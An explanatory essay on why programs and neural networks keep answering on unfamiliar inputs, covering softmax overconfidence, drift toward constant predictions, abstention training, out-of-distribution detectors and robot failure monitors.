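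Expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected from human specialists, may still give an answer when asked about something entirely outside their subject. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) gives the hypothetical example of a program for diagnosing skin diseases. Told about a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body, the program might decide that the car had measles. A similar program in Lenat's 2019 lecture slides, *The Promise and Limitations of AI*, asks whether there are spots on the body, what color they are, and whether there are more on the trunk than elsewhere, then concludes with 92.71 percent certainty that the patient has measles. Someone could answer all three questions about a rusty car, and none of the answers would show that the patient isn't a person.

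In his talk *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, Lenat made the same point about Mycin, a real program that advised doctors on infections. He said that if you asked Mycin for help with a broken bicycle, it would output the kind of meningitis the bicycle most likely had. This too was an illustration rather than a test result.

Researchers called such programs "brittle". Lenat and Feigenbaum used the word for programs that perform well up to the edge of their knowledge and then suddenly become incompetent. An incompetent program can still give an answer instead of stopping. The computer scientist John McCarthy observed that expert systems "usually do not recognize their own limitations" (quoted in Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, *CYC*, 1985).

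Programmers could add a rule that the patient must be human, but they would have to think of it first. Lenat describes a medical rule that if a patient reports a symptom, the patient has it. Sooner or later a patient lies about, say, a family history of insanity, and someone adds an exception for topics patients might lie about. The next mistake leads to another exception. Lenat proposed giving programs a very large store of common-sense knowledge from which they could infer how a rule might fail. In a small example, his program derived about half a dozen ways the symptom rule could fail, including a lying patient and a doctor who did not understand the answer.

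Knight, MCAS and the expert systems cannot show how often programs carry on, because people remember them for their striking errors. Many programs must have received unforeseen input and stopped with an error message that nobody wrote about. But the cases do show that explicit rules are not enough to make a machine halt.

### The same program with and without a halt

The clearest test would be to take one program and change only whether it halts. Rinard, Cadar and colleagues (2004) came close to this in *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*. They studied five widely used programs written in C, which normally does not check whether a program stays within the memory set aside for a piece of data. Each program had a known error that made it write past the end of that memory on certain unusual inputs. Attackers can exploit these errors to run code of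 their choosing.

The researchers compiled each program, that is, translated its source code into machine instructions, in three ways:

- The standard version had no added checks. It wrote over neighboring data and usually crashed some time later.
- The bounds-checked version stopped with an error message at the first invalid access.
- The failure-oblivious version detected the invalid access and continued. It threw away any value that the program tried to write outside the block, and it made up a value when the program tried to read from outside.

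All three versions had the same source code, except for small corrections the researchers made to keep harmless comparisons from stopping the bounds-checked versions of two programs.

Pine, an email program, shows why someone might want a program to continue. A message with an unusual sender line made the bounds-checked version stop while loading the mailbox. Restarting did not help because the message was still there, so the user could not read any mail until someone removed that message with another program. The failure-oblivious version cut the sender line short and continued. The list of messages showed only the beginning of long sender lines anyway, and when the user opened the message, a different part of the program displayed the full line.

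Sendmail, which delivers email between computers, made a memory error every time it checked for work. This made the bounds-checked version useless, while the failure-oblivious version handled hundreds of thousands of messages over several days and delivered them all correctly.

A halt did much less harm in Apache, a web server that divides its work among several processes and replaces any that stop. Both modified versions kept serving web pages. But when the researchers flooded the server with requests that triggered the error, the failure-oblivious version handled 5.7 times as many legitimate requests as the bounds-checked one, which spent much of its time replacing processes.

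Rinard and colleagues found that the choice of invented values mattered. Midnight Commander, a file manager, sometimes searched past the end of a block of memory for a slash character. If the invented values never included a slash, the search would never end. The researchers therefore supplied a sequence that ran through all the small whole numbers, which computers also use to represent characters. They included extra zeros and ones because programs read those most often.

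They expected the method to suit servers best, because an error in one request rarely affects the next. They considered it less suitable for many numerical programs, in which one wrong value can spread through the whole calculation. They also warned that it could make a program take an execution path its programmers had not anticipated, and that developers might become less careful if errors no longer caused crashes. Five programs with known errors of one kind are too few to establish how often continuing is safe, but they show that whether a program halts can depend on the compiler rather than on the rules its programmers wrote.

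Continuing past an unforeseen error also worked partly because other checks came later. The email program Mutt had a bug in how it converted the names of mail folders. The failure-oblivious version cut an unusual name short and asked the mail server for a folder that didn't exist. The server returned an error, which Mutt already had code to handle. In Sendmail, a check on address length rejected the message that had triggered the memory error.

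The premise that programmed machines tend to halt is therefore only partly right. They often halt when an explicit check catches an error or a narrow interface keeps it out, but otherwise they tend to carry on. The vending machine's coin slot is a narrow interface with a check behind it, while the measles program would accept any patient whose spots someone could describe.

Programmed systems have a practical advantage because the people who wrote them can usually interpret their intermediate values, such as the number of shares already bought or the angle of a wing. Once an engineer thinks of a danger, a few lines of code are often enough to compare such values and stop the machine. Knight's router could have compared the orders it sent with the orders it received, and MCAS could have compared two sensors, but somebody had to decide to include these simple checks.

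## Why a neural network answers every input, and how confidently

Knight's router and MCAS carried on because nobody had written a check that would have stopped them. A neural network, the most common kind of learned system today, carries on because its arithmetic gives a result for any numbers. It multiplies its input by its parameters, adds constants, applies a few simple functions and repeats this over many layers. The ten-class animal classifier therefore scores random static just as it scores a photograph of a horse. An image of the wrong dimensions would cause an error, but only in the ordinary program code that runs the network.

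### How scores become probabilities

Most classifiers convert their scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. If the K classes have the scores z_1 to z_K, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

where exp(z) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Every probability is above zero, and together they always add up to 1. The classifier normally reports the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

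Suppose a three-class network gives horse, cow and sheep the scores 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into 67, 24 and 9 percent. If a picture of a bicycle produces much weaker scores of −8, −9 and −10, the percentages are the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The output therefore doesn't show that the bicycle scored low in every class.

The network also can't give all three classes a low probability. The closest it can get to "none of these" is an even split of 33 percent each, but a blurred photograph of a sheep might produce the same split. A user can't tell from the split whether the picture shows one of the three animals unclearly or something else.

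The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts two assumptions a designer can make. The closed-set assumption is that the training data contains every class. Under the open-set assumption, other classes exist and may appear in use, and the model should ideally recognize them as unknown. Softmax over the known classes builds in the closed-set assumption.

So the premise that learned systems keep producing outputs is true of a standard classifier because of how it is built. Its confidence could still serve as a warning if it fell toward an even split between the classes on unfamiliar pictures. Researchers have found that it sometimes falls this way and sometimes rises toward certainty.

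### Why confidence can rise toward certainty

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of networks becomes almost certain about nearly any input if the input is extreme enough. The family consists of networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The proof goes as follows:

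1. Each ReLU unit is either on (passing its number through) or off. As long as no unit switches, every class score is an affine function of the input, which means a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.
2. The switching points divide the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. The network is affine inside each region, so the whole network is "piecewise affine".
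3. Take any input x and multiply all its values by a growing factor a. The result moves away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't return to one it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
4. In that last region, each class score rises or falls at a constant rate as a grows. The class with the highest rate pulls ahead of the others, and its lead grows without limit.
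5. Softmax turns the growing lead into a probability that approaches 1.

With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap between their scores and equals 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)). Suppose the gap along some line is 0.5 + 0.8a:

| Factor a | Gap between the scores | Confidence | Implied chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.79 | about 1 in 5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.989 | about 1 in 90 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 0.9998 | about 1 in 5,000 |

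Multiplying a picture's pixel values by ten adds no evidence about what the picture shows. The network becomes more confident only because it extends the last slope it learned into a region where it had no data.

A common way to correct overconfidence is to divide all scores by a constant, called the temperature, but this doesn't prevent the effect. With a temperature of 10, the gap in the example reaches 8.5 at a factor of about 106 instead of 10. Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't help either, because the confidence on these inputs is high.

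The theorem requires that no two classes have exactly the same weights in a region, because the gap between their scores would then never grow. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network. The result holds for almost every direction, since two classes may tie exactly along a few lines. It also concerns a limit, so it doesn't establish how far an input has to move before the confidence becomes extreme.

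The theorem's most restrictive condition is that inputs can grow without bound. This may be realistic for a temperature or an income, but the pixel values of an image usually lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. To find out how much this matters, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by an increasing factor until a network was 99.9 percent confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes.

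Most of the enlarged images had pixel values above the valid maximum of 1, so the researchers cut those values back to 1. At a factor of 8, about seven-eighths of the values end up at the maximum, so the image is mostly white with scattered specks. The networks still gave more than 95 percent confidence to about 99 percent or more of these images. Limiting pixel values removes the mathematical guarantee, but it did not prevent overconfidence on this kind of image.

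The proof also depends on ReLU, and many newer networks use smoother functions such as GELU. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small GELU networks to square numbers, using only numbers between −3 and 3. Given 200, one network returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. Of 15 such networks, 14 produced outputs that grew without limit in both directions. These networks predict a quantity rather than a class, but the cause is similar. A network performs the same operation far from its training data as it does near them, so nothing in the form of the answer marks it as a guess.

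Some learned classifiers behave differently. A radial-basis network compares an input with stored examples and computes scores from the similarities, which shrink rapidly with distance. For example, if the similarity is exp(−d²), it is 0.37 at a distance of 1 and about 0.0001 at a distance of 3. Far from every stored example, all the class scores are close to zero, so softmax gives each of K classes a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues proved this too and calculated what distance is enough. A radial-basis network with ten classes will be about 10 percent confident on such an input, but it will still give an answer unless someone adds a rule for rejecting the input.

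### Why confidence often falls instead

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that networks often become less confident as inputs become less familiar. Their predictions drift toward the "optimal constant solution", the best single prediction a network could make if it had to ignore its input. For a classifier, this is the share of each class in the training data. A classifier trained on equal numbers of ten kinds of animal would drift toward giving each kind a probability of 10 percent. For a network that predicts a person's age along with a margin of error, the optimal constant solution is the average age with a wide margin.

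The researchers tested this on eight datasets, covering both images and text. In some tests the unfamiliar inputs were natural, such as sketches for a network trained on photographs, or skin images from patients in other countries. In others the researchers created them, for example by blurring photographs of faces. To measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs was, they trained a second, simple model to distinguish it from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the main network's predictions came to the constant. The pattern held for several network designs and for three loss functions. (A loss function is the measure of error that training tries to reduce.)

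Each layer of a network multiplies its input features by weights and then usually adds constants called biases. Training tunes the weights to patterns common in the training data. In the researchers' explanation, an unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so the multiplication gives smaller numbers, and the signal shrinks further from layer to layer. The biases don't depend on the input, so they increasingly determine the output. When the researchers fed zeros into a late layer to see what the biases produced on their own, the output was close to the optimal constant solution.

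A simplified ten-class network shows how the strength of a feature affects confidence. Its score for "horse" is half the strength of a horse feature plus a bias of 0.1, and its other nine scores are fixed at 0.1. A clear photograph of a horse gives the feature a strength of 10, so the horse score is 5.1 and the confidence is 94 percent. A crude sketch gives a strength of only 0.4, so the horse score is 0.3 and the confidence is 12 percent, close to the 10 percent of an even split.

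Kang and colleagues also reported exceptions. Adversarial images, which are altered slightly to mislead a network, moved a digit classifier's predictions further from the constant, and their features became larger instead of smaller. Speckled noise had a similar effect on the predictions of a network that estimated ages from faces, although blurring had moved them toward the constant. The network gave higher ages to faces with more speckles, and the researchers suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An input can therefore be unfamiliar overall and still contain strong signs of something the network has learned. The researchers say they can't yet specify exactly when the drift occurs.

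### How both results can be true

Most of the apparent conflict arises because the two studies made inputs unfamiliar in different ways. Kang and colleagues mainly changed an input's content or style, which weakened the signal. Hein and colleagues multiplied the whole input by a growing factor, which strengthened whatever signal was left. In the simplified network, the sketch gives the horse feature a strength of 0.4. Multiplying the input by 25 raises that strength to 10 but leaves the biases unchanged, so the confidence returns to 94 percent.

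The results also differ because the drift is an average over many inputs, while the theorem describes a limit. Hein and colleagues' own measurements on ordinary images agree with a partial drift in the direction Kang and colleagues describe. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95 percent on new pictures from its ten classes of animals and vehicles, and 80 percent on photographs of house numbers. Their digit network fell from 99 percent on digits to 82 percent on handwritten letters and 46 percent on blurred noise. The 80 percent on house numbers is still far above the 10 percent that an even split among the classes would give. When the researchers searched near the noise images for ones that would raise the confidence as much as possible, the average reached 100 percent in both networks.

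The network's design also affects how large its outputs can become. Many current networks contain layer normalization, a step that rescales the numbers in a layer so that their average is 0 and their spread is 1. If all the numbers going into this step become a hundred times larger, the numbers coming out stay the same. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single such step keeps a network's expected output within a finite limit for every input. Their proof concerns idealized networks of infinite width, but in their experiments the step also kept ordinary small networks from producing ever larger outputs.

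Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that layer normalization therefore prevents confidence from approaching 1 in the way Hein and colleagues describe. Batch normalization, a related method, may not prevent this, because it rescales by amounts calculated from the training data, so an extreme input remains extreme. Even when the scores are limited, confidence can be very high. In the two-class example, a maximum gap of 8.5 would still allow a confidence of 99.98 percent.

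Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that bounded outputs can still be wrong. In one test, they trained networks on small proteins and asked them to predict a structural measurement for larger ones. Networks with layer normalization explained 50 percent of the variation among the large proteins, compared with 31 percent for a network without it. All the networks did better on small proteins, explaining about 60 percent of the variation.

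Rocha and colleagues reconcile the findings in a similar way. They expect outputs to grow without limit in networks without normalization that predict a quantity from a few inputs, and to settle near a constant in large networks with many inputs. They add that settling can be more dangerous, since a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than an absurd one. An age of 900 would alert anyone, but an age of 38 for a photograph of a dog's face would look normal in a spreadsheet. The drift provides some warning only if the network also predicts a margin of error, which then widens.

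### Building in a way to decline

The drift toward a constant suggests that designers can make a network decline unfamiliar inputs by training it on a task where the best constant guess is to abstain. Kang and colleagues demonstrated this with CIFAR-10. They gave a network eleven possible actions, one for each class and one for abstaining, and trained it to predict the reward for each. A correct class earned 1 point, a wrong class lost 4, and abstaining earned nothing. The system then took the action with the highest predicted reward.

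With ten equally common classes, a blind guess is right one time in ten, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, compared with 0 for abstaining. As the pictures became noisier, the predicted rewards moved toward these averages and the system abstained more often. A standard classifier trained on the same pictures almost never abstained, because the correct action in its training was always to name a class. On three other image datasets, the system that predicted rewards also did about as well as the standard classifier on familiar pictures, and its advantage grew as the pictures became less familiar.

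The size of the penalty determines which default the network acquires. If the penalty for a wrong class were only 0.05 points, a blind guess would score 0.055 points on average, more than abstaining, so the same drift would lead the network to guess. The method also fails on inputs where the drift fails, such as adversarial images.

Another option is to include strange inputs in the training. Hein and colleagues trained networks to assign equal probability to every class on noise images and on the most misleading variations of them they could find. For CIFAR-10, this reduced the average confidence from 83 to 10 percent on noise and from 80 to 26 percent on house numbers. It stayed at 76 percent on photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes. Multiplying the pixel values of noise images could still make the network 99.9 percent confident, although the median factor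 required rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

A designer can also add "none of these" as an extra class and train it on a varied collection of unrelated pictures. This provides the missing output, but the network scores an ordinary extra class in the same way as the others. Far from the data, the output is whichever class's score has the highest slope, and that may not be the extra class.

Rashid and colleagues made the extra class's score a weighted sum of the squares of the last layer's features, with only positive weights. The known classes' scores are weighted sums of the features themselves, so the extra score grows faster as the features grow. Suppose the leading known class has a score of 0.8a and the extra class a score of 0.01a² − 2. At a = 10 the scores are 8 and −1, so the known class wins. At a = 100 they are 80 and 98, and the network answers "none of these" with near certainty. The researchers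 proved that in a ReLU network the extra class eventually wins along almost every direction.

They compared the designs by setting a threshold at which each network accepted 95 percent of familiar pictures, then counting how many unfamiliar inputs it also accepted. The far-away inputs were random images multiplied by 10,000, and the realistic ones came mostly from other image collections:

| Design | Far-away inputs accepted (CIFAR-10 network) | Realistic unfamiliar images accepted (CIFAR-10 network) | Realistic unfamiliar images accepted (CIFAR-100 network) |
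|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 100% | 51% | 77% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 6% | 28% |
| Extra class with squared features | 0% | 6% | 26% |

The 20 percent is an average over five training runs, and its margin of error suggests that one run accepted every far-away input while the other four accepted none. On realistic images, the two kinds of extra class did about equally well. Most of the improvement on those images came from having the class and training it on 300,000 unrelated pictures, and the squares mattered mainly for extreme inputs. The CIFAR-100 networks with an extra class still accepted more than a quarter of the unfamiliar images. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* notes that there may be infinitely many unknown classes, so nobody can list them all for training.

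### Large models with and without the option

With large models, it is less clear which inputs count as unknown. A vision-language model such as CLIP has learned to match pictures with text, so a user can have it classify pictures by supplying a list of labels. *Beyond Retraining* (2025) notes that these models still treat every picture as belonging to one of the labels and lack a reliable way to reject those that don't. But *What Remains OOD?* (2026) points out that the model may be able to recognize something that isn't on the list. If a user supplies ten animal names and a picture of a bicycle, the model will choose an animal, although it might have chosen "bicycle" had that been an option.

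*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three commercial "decision models": TypeSafe AI's Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. These models return a probability for each choice in a list instead of writing text, and the probabilities add up to 1, as with softmax. Even when no choice was correct, the average confidence of the answers ranged from 49 to 87 percent, depending on the model and the task.

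Munot then added "none of the above" to some of these lists. When the other choices came at random from elsewhere in the dataset, the models selected it 93 to 100 percent of the time. They did much worse on legal cases, where they had to identify which of ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a state had violated. When the state had violated none of the ten, the models chose "none of the above" only 7 to 37 percent of the time. The option therefore worked very well when the other choices were plainly irrelevant, but not when they were plausible.

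In the same study, GPT-6 Luna Decisions was a partial exception, because it can refuse a request and return no probabilities. It refused 46 percent of the lists of random choices, while Jev and d1 never refused. When Munot added a suitable passage or "none of the above" to one list it had refused, Luna answered. But Luna also refused about 5 percent of the lists that contained only copies of a correct choice, and because it gives no reason for a refusal, a user can't tell whether the refusal was justified.

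Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a correct choice may get a low probability only because another choice got most of the total. Asked which passages help to determine which of two tennis players is older, all three models gave more than 90 percent to one player's date of birth and less than 10 percent to the other's, though the question requires both. Five identical copies of a correct passage, tool description or legal article also received unequal probabilities, and the average gap between the highest and lowest copy ranged from 17 to 79 percentage points.

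A language model that writes text also uses softmax, usually over tens of thousands of words and word fragments. It always produces a next word, but it can still decline to answer by writing "I don't know" or "none of these is right". Training and instructions determine how often it does so.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, gave nine language models 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions from which they had removed the correct answer. The instructions told the models to write "ABSTAIN" if no option was valid and stated that a wrong choice would cost a point. The models still picked a wrong option in 10 to 52 percent of cases. The figure was 12 percent for GPT-5 and 21 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. (The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026.)

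Ignorance explains only part of this. Kim and Jung also examined the questions that each model had answered correctly every time when the right answer was on the list. When it was missing, the models still chose a wrong option in 9 to 46 percent of cases. In further tests of the instructions on six of the models, raising the penalty from half a point to two points made little difference. Telling the models explicitly that there might be no valid option helped more, reducing Gemini 3.0 Flash's wrong choices on these questions from 31 to 9 percent.

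Training can change a model's default response to unfamiliar questions, as Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They gave Llama 2 7B, a fairly small language model, additional training on questions and answers, including some about things it had not learned before. Since the model could not work out those answers, the best it could do was learn what kind of answer usually followed an unfamiliar question. It then gave that kind of answer to new unfamiliar questions. In one experiment, the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were always B or C, and the model's predictions on new unfamiliar questions moved toward an even split between B and C.

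Rewards had the same effect as in the image classifier. In one version of a four-option test, a correct answer earned 2 points, while a wrong answer or an abstention lost 3. A blind guess then averages −1.75 points, which is better than abstaining, and the model guessed more often as questions became less familiar. When abstaining carried no penalty, the model abstained more often as questions became less familiar.

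The researchers also trained three versions of the model on trivia questions. The first version's training data gave a factual answer to every question, and the model made up more answers as new questions became less familiar. The second version's data gave "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, and the model used that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. The third version's data included "I don't know" equally often, but regardless of whether a question was familiar. That model also learned the reply, but used it no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones.

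## Detecting that an input is unfamiliar

Designers who can't retrain a model to decline can add a separate check. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each input and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. The designer chooses the response, such as stopping the machine, passing the input to a person, or switching to a simpler method.

Suppose the score is a classifier's confidence. Engineers run 1,000 familiar pictures through the classifier, and 50 of them score below 0.62. If they set the threshold at 0.62, about 5 percent of familiar pictures will be wrongly flagged as unfamiliar. They can choose the threshold this way without any unfamiliar pictures, but then they don't know how many unfamiliar pictures will score above it.

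### Two measures and what they leave out

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using confidence in this way and set out standard tests for it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). When they fed random noise to a network that classified handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91 percent, high enough to reassure a user who saw only that figure. Real digits usually received even higher confidence, so a threshold could still separate most of the noise from the digits.

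The main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector catches against the share of familiar inputs that it wrongly flags, as the detection threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. If three familiar inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.4, the familiar input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83 percent. Guessing gives 50 percent. Using the digit network's confidence as the score gave an AUROC of 90 percent on the noise.

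The other usual measure, FPR@95, is the rate of false alarms at 95 percent detection. Researchers set the threshold so that the detector flags 95 percent of unfamiliar inputs, then measure the share of familiar inputs it also flags. Many papers use the same name for the reverse measure, which Rashid and colleagues used. That is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector misses when the threshold accepts 95 percent of familiar ones.

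Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but the value of an alarm does. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is novel, and a detector catches 95 percent of novel inputs with false alarms on 5 percent of familiar ones. In 100,000 inputs, the results would be:

| | Novel inputs | Familiar inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| No alarm | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2 percent, are real. A machine that handled one input every ten seconds and halted on every alarm would stop about every three minutes, although something novel would turn up only about once in three hours. Its operators would have a motive to disable the detector, just as factory workers have a motive to tamper with safety equipment that keeps stopping production. For even half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about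 0.1 percent.

The example also assumes a better detector than the confidence-based ones tested in practice. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar pictures, scores based on confidence missed more than 60 percent of the unfamiliar ones on average. At that rate, the detector in the table would catch fewer than 40 of the 100 novel inputs and still raise 4,995 false alarms, so less than 1 percent of its alarms would be real.

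Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is not ideal when one kind of input is much rarer than the other. They therefore also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the share of unfamiliar inputs detected. In one of their tests, 4.5 percent of the news stories were on subjects absent from the classifier's training data. The AUROC was 92 percent, but the area under the precision-recall curve was only 56 percent.

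### Four kinds of score and how they fail

A network's confidence can approach certainty on extreme inputs, and low confidence may mean only that the network can't decide between its classes, as with the blurred sheep. Li and colleagues measured the effect of this ambiguity using ImageNet photographs that show several objects, which give a network good reason to be unsure of the label even though the picture is familiar. Confidence distinguished these photographs from pictures of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60 percent. The networks were also as confident on pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as on familiar pictures.

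A second kind of score measures distance. The last layers of a network turn each picture into a list of numbers called features, and the detector checks how far these are from the features of the training pictures. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance. If z is the list of features, μ the average for a class, and Σ the matrix that describes how the features vary together, the squared distance is

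d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

With a single feature, d is the number of standard deviations between the input and the class average. A raw difference of 2 is therefore more unusual in a feature that hardly varies than in one that varies a lot. The detector uses the distance to the nearest class.

Distance measures fail to detect an unfamiliar input when the network never learned the features that distinguish it from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had never required it to tell cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from familiar inputs with an AUROC of 54 percent, barely better than guessing.

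Useless features can obscure useful ones. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) examined a network trained on CIFAR-100 that had to recognize pictures from CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar. About 120 directions in its feature space separated the two collections. The many others did not, but they still added to the Mahalanobis distance, and the AUROC was 75 percent. Li and colleagues improved the score by more than 10 points on average by keeping only the most useful directions. However, they needed examples of the unfamiliar pictures to find those directions, and the best directions for one collection made detection worse on others. According to *Mahalanobis++* (2025), the overall size of the features also varies more than the method assumes, which degrades detection further.

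A third kind of score measures disagreement within an ensemble. Engineers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and treat an input as suspicious if the networks' answers differ. Disagreement reflects uncertainty about which network the training data support. That uncertainty shrinks as the data grow, so the networks may come to agree on unfamiliar inputs too. Li and colleagues demonstrated this effect with a related method that represents many possible settings of a network's last layer. With more training data, the method got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of a single network.

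The fourth approach is to model the inputs. A generative model learns how probable different pictures are, so an unfamiliar picture should get a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained such a model on CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles and found that it gave photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 pictures. The model used 2.39 bits to encode each colour value in the house-number photographs and 3.46 bits in the new CIFAR-10 pictures, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Two other types of generative model did the same.

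A perfect generative model would not solve the problem either, because it describes only the familiar inputs. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar values follow a bell curve centered on 0 and novel values follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally likely under the familiar curve, so they get the same likelihood score. But 2 is about seven times as likely under the novel curve as under the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times as likely under the familiar curve as under the novel one. A detector needs some information about the novel curve to use that difference.

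### Blurred pictures and current detectors

A picture can be unfamiliar even if it belongs to a class the classifier knows, such as a blurred photograph of a horse. The classifier could safely keep answering if its confidence fell as much as its accuracy did. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether this happens by distorting photographs in 16 ways at five strengths. They measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers. If a network is 90 percent confident on a group of pictures and gets 60 percent right, the gap for that group is 30 percentage points.

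As pictures were distorted more, accuracy and calibration got worse for every method tested. Temperature scaling tuned on undistorted pictures gave good calibration on similar pictures, but calibration error rose sharply under stronger distortion. On ad-click data, temperature scaling made the predicted probabilities less accurate. Ensembles performed best on most tests, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Checking calibration before release therefore does not establish that a model's confidence will remain trustworthy once the inputs change.

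Detection of new classes has improved since then, but slowly and unevenly. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, compared their own score with 16 others in five combinations of network and training data. Some of their AUROC results, in percent, were:

| Score | Older network (ResNet-18) trained on CIFAR-100 | Transformer (ViT) trained on ImageNet | Average of all five settings |
|---|---|---|---|
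| Confidence | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.2 |
| Distance to nearby training pictures | 81.5 | 44.8 | 72.7 |
| ComboOOD, which adds two distances | 87.7 | 71.2 | 80.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance with rescaled features | 81.1 | 84.1 | 83.6 |
| CORE | 82.1 | 84.3 | 84.9 |

The best score in the first setting was among the weaker ones in the second, partly because the detectors had only about 13 training pictures per class for ImageNet. With the full training set, the distance to nearby pictures reached 77.8 percent and ComboOOD 83.7 percent. But an engineer who doesn't know what kinds of novelty to expect has no sound way to choose among the scores.

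CORE splits a picture's features into two parts. One part determines the network's score for its chosen class, and the other has no effect on that score. Yang and colleagues found that pictures from the same class also resemble one another in the second part. An unfamiliar object may therefore be classified as a dog with high confidence even though the second part of its features looks nothing like a dog's. CORE combines a score for each part, so an anomaly in either can flag the input as unfamiliar. Ten years after Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, this raised the average AUROC from 79 to 85 percent.

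### Robots that fail in unfamiliar situations

Many current robots run on a learned policy, a model that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. Engineers mainly want to know whether the robot is about to fail, so for robots it is more useful to detect impending failure than unfamiliar inputs. A new tablecloth, for example, may be unfamiliar without causing any trouble.

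Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, describe a detector that raises an alarm only when two signs are present. The first is unfamiliar camera images. They train one network to copy the outputs of another, which has random parameters, on images from successful runs. The copy becomes less accurate on images unlike those, so the gap between the two outputs serves as the score. The second sign is uncertainty about how to move. The policy generates many possible movements for the same moment, and the detector measures how widely they scatter. If the robot could pass an obstacle on either the left or the right, the movements form two tight clusters and the score is fairly low. The score is high when the movements are spread out.

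The detector raises an alarm only if both scores stay high for a short time. Römer and colleagues set the thresholds by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a sample of successful runs to limit the rate of false alarms on new successful runs. In five simulated and real environments, their detector was more accurate and warned earlier than the methods they compared it with.

A robot may also fail while acting consistently. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel that checks whether the robot's successive plans agree with one another. Sentinel also has a vision-language model watch a video of the robot and judge whether the task is progressing, which can catch a robot that consistently does something useless. Römer and colleagues object that such video checks raise the alarm only after the error is visible.

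Detectors are still far from reliable. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) reports about 76 percent balanced accuracy in simulation, averaged over the best result for each of its scores. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing would give 50 percent.

Conformal prediction's guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested failure detectors on runs that differed, for example because of clutter, new objects or a reworded instruction. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures caught, and averaged it over nine threshold settings. On a real robot arm running a policy called π0, an existing detector scored 0.41. Adding altered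 scenes and instructions to its training and calibration data raised the score to 0.54, but an alarm that sounded on every run would have scored 0.73. With another policy, π0-FAST, the existing detector scored 0.75, the one with added data scored 0.81, and an alarm on every run would have scored 0.77.

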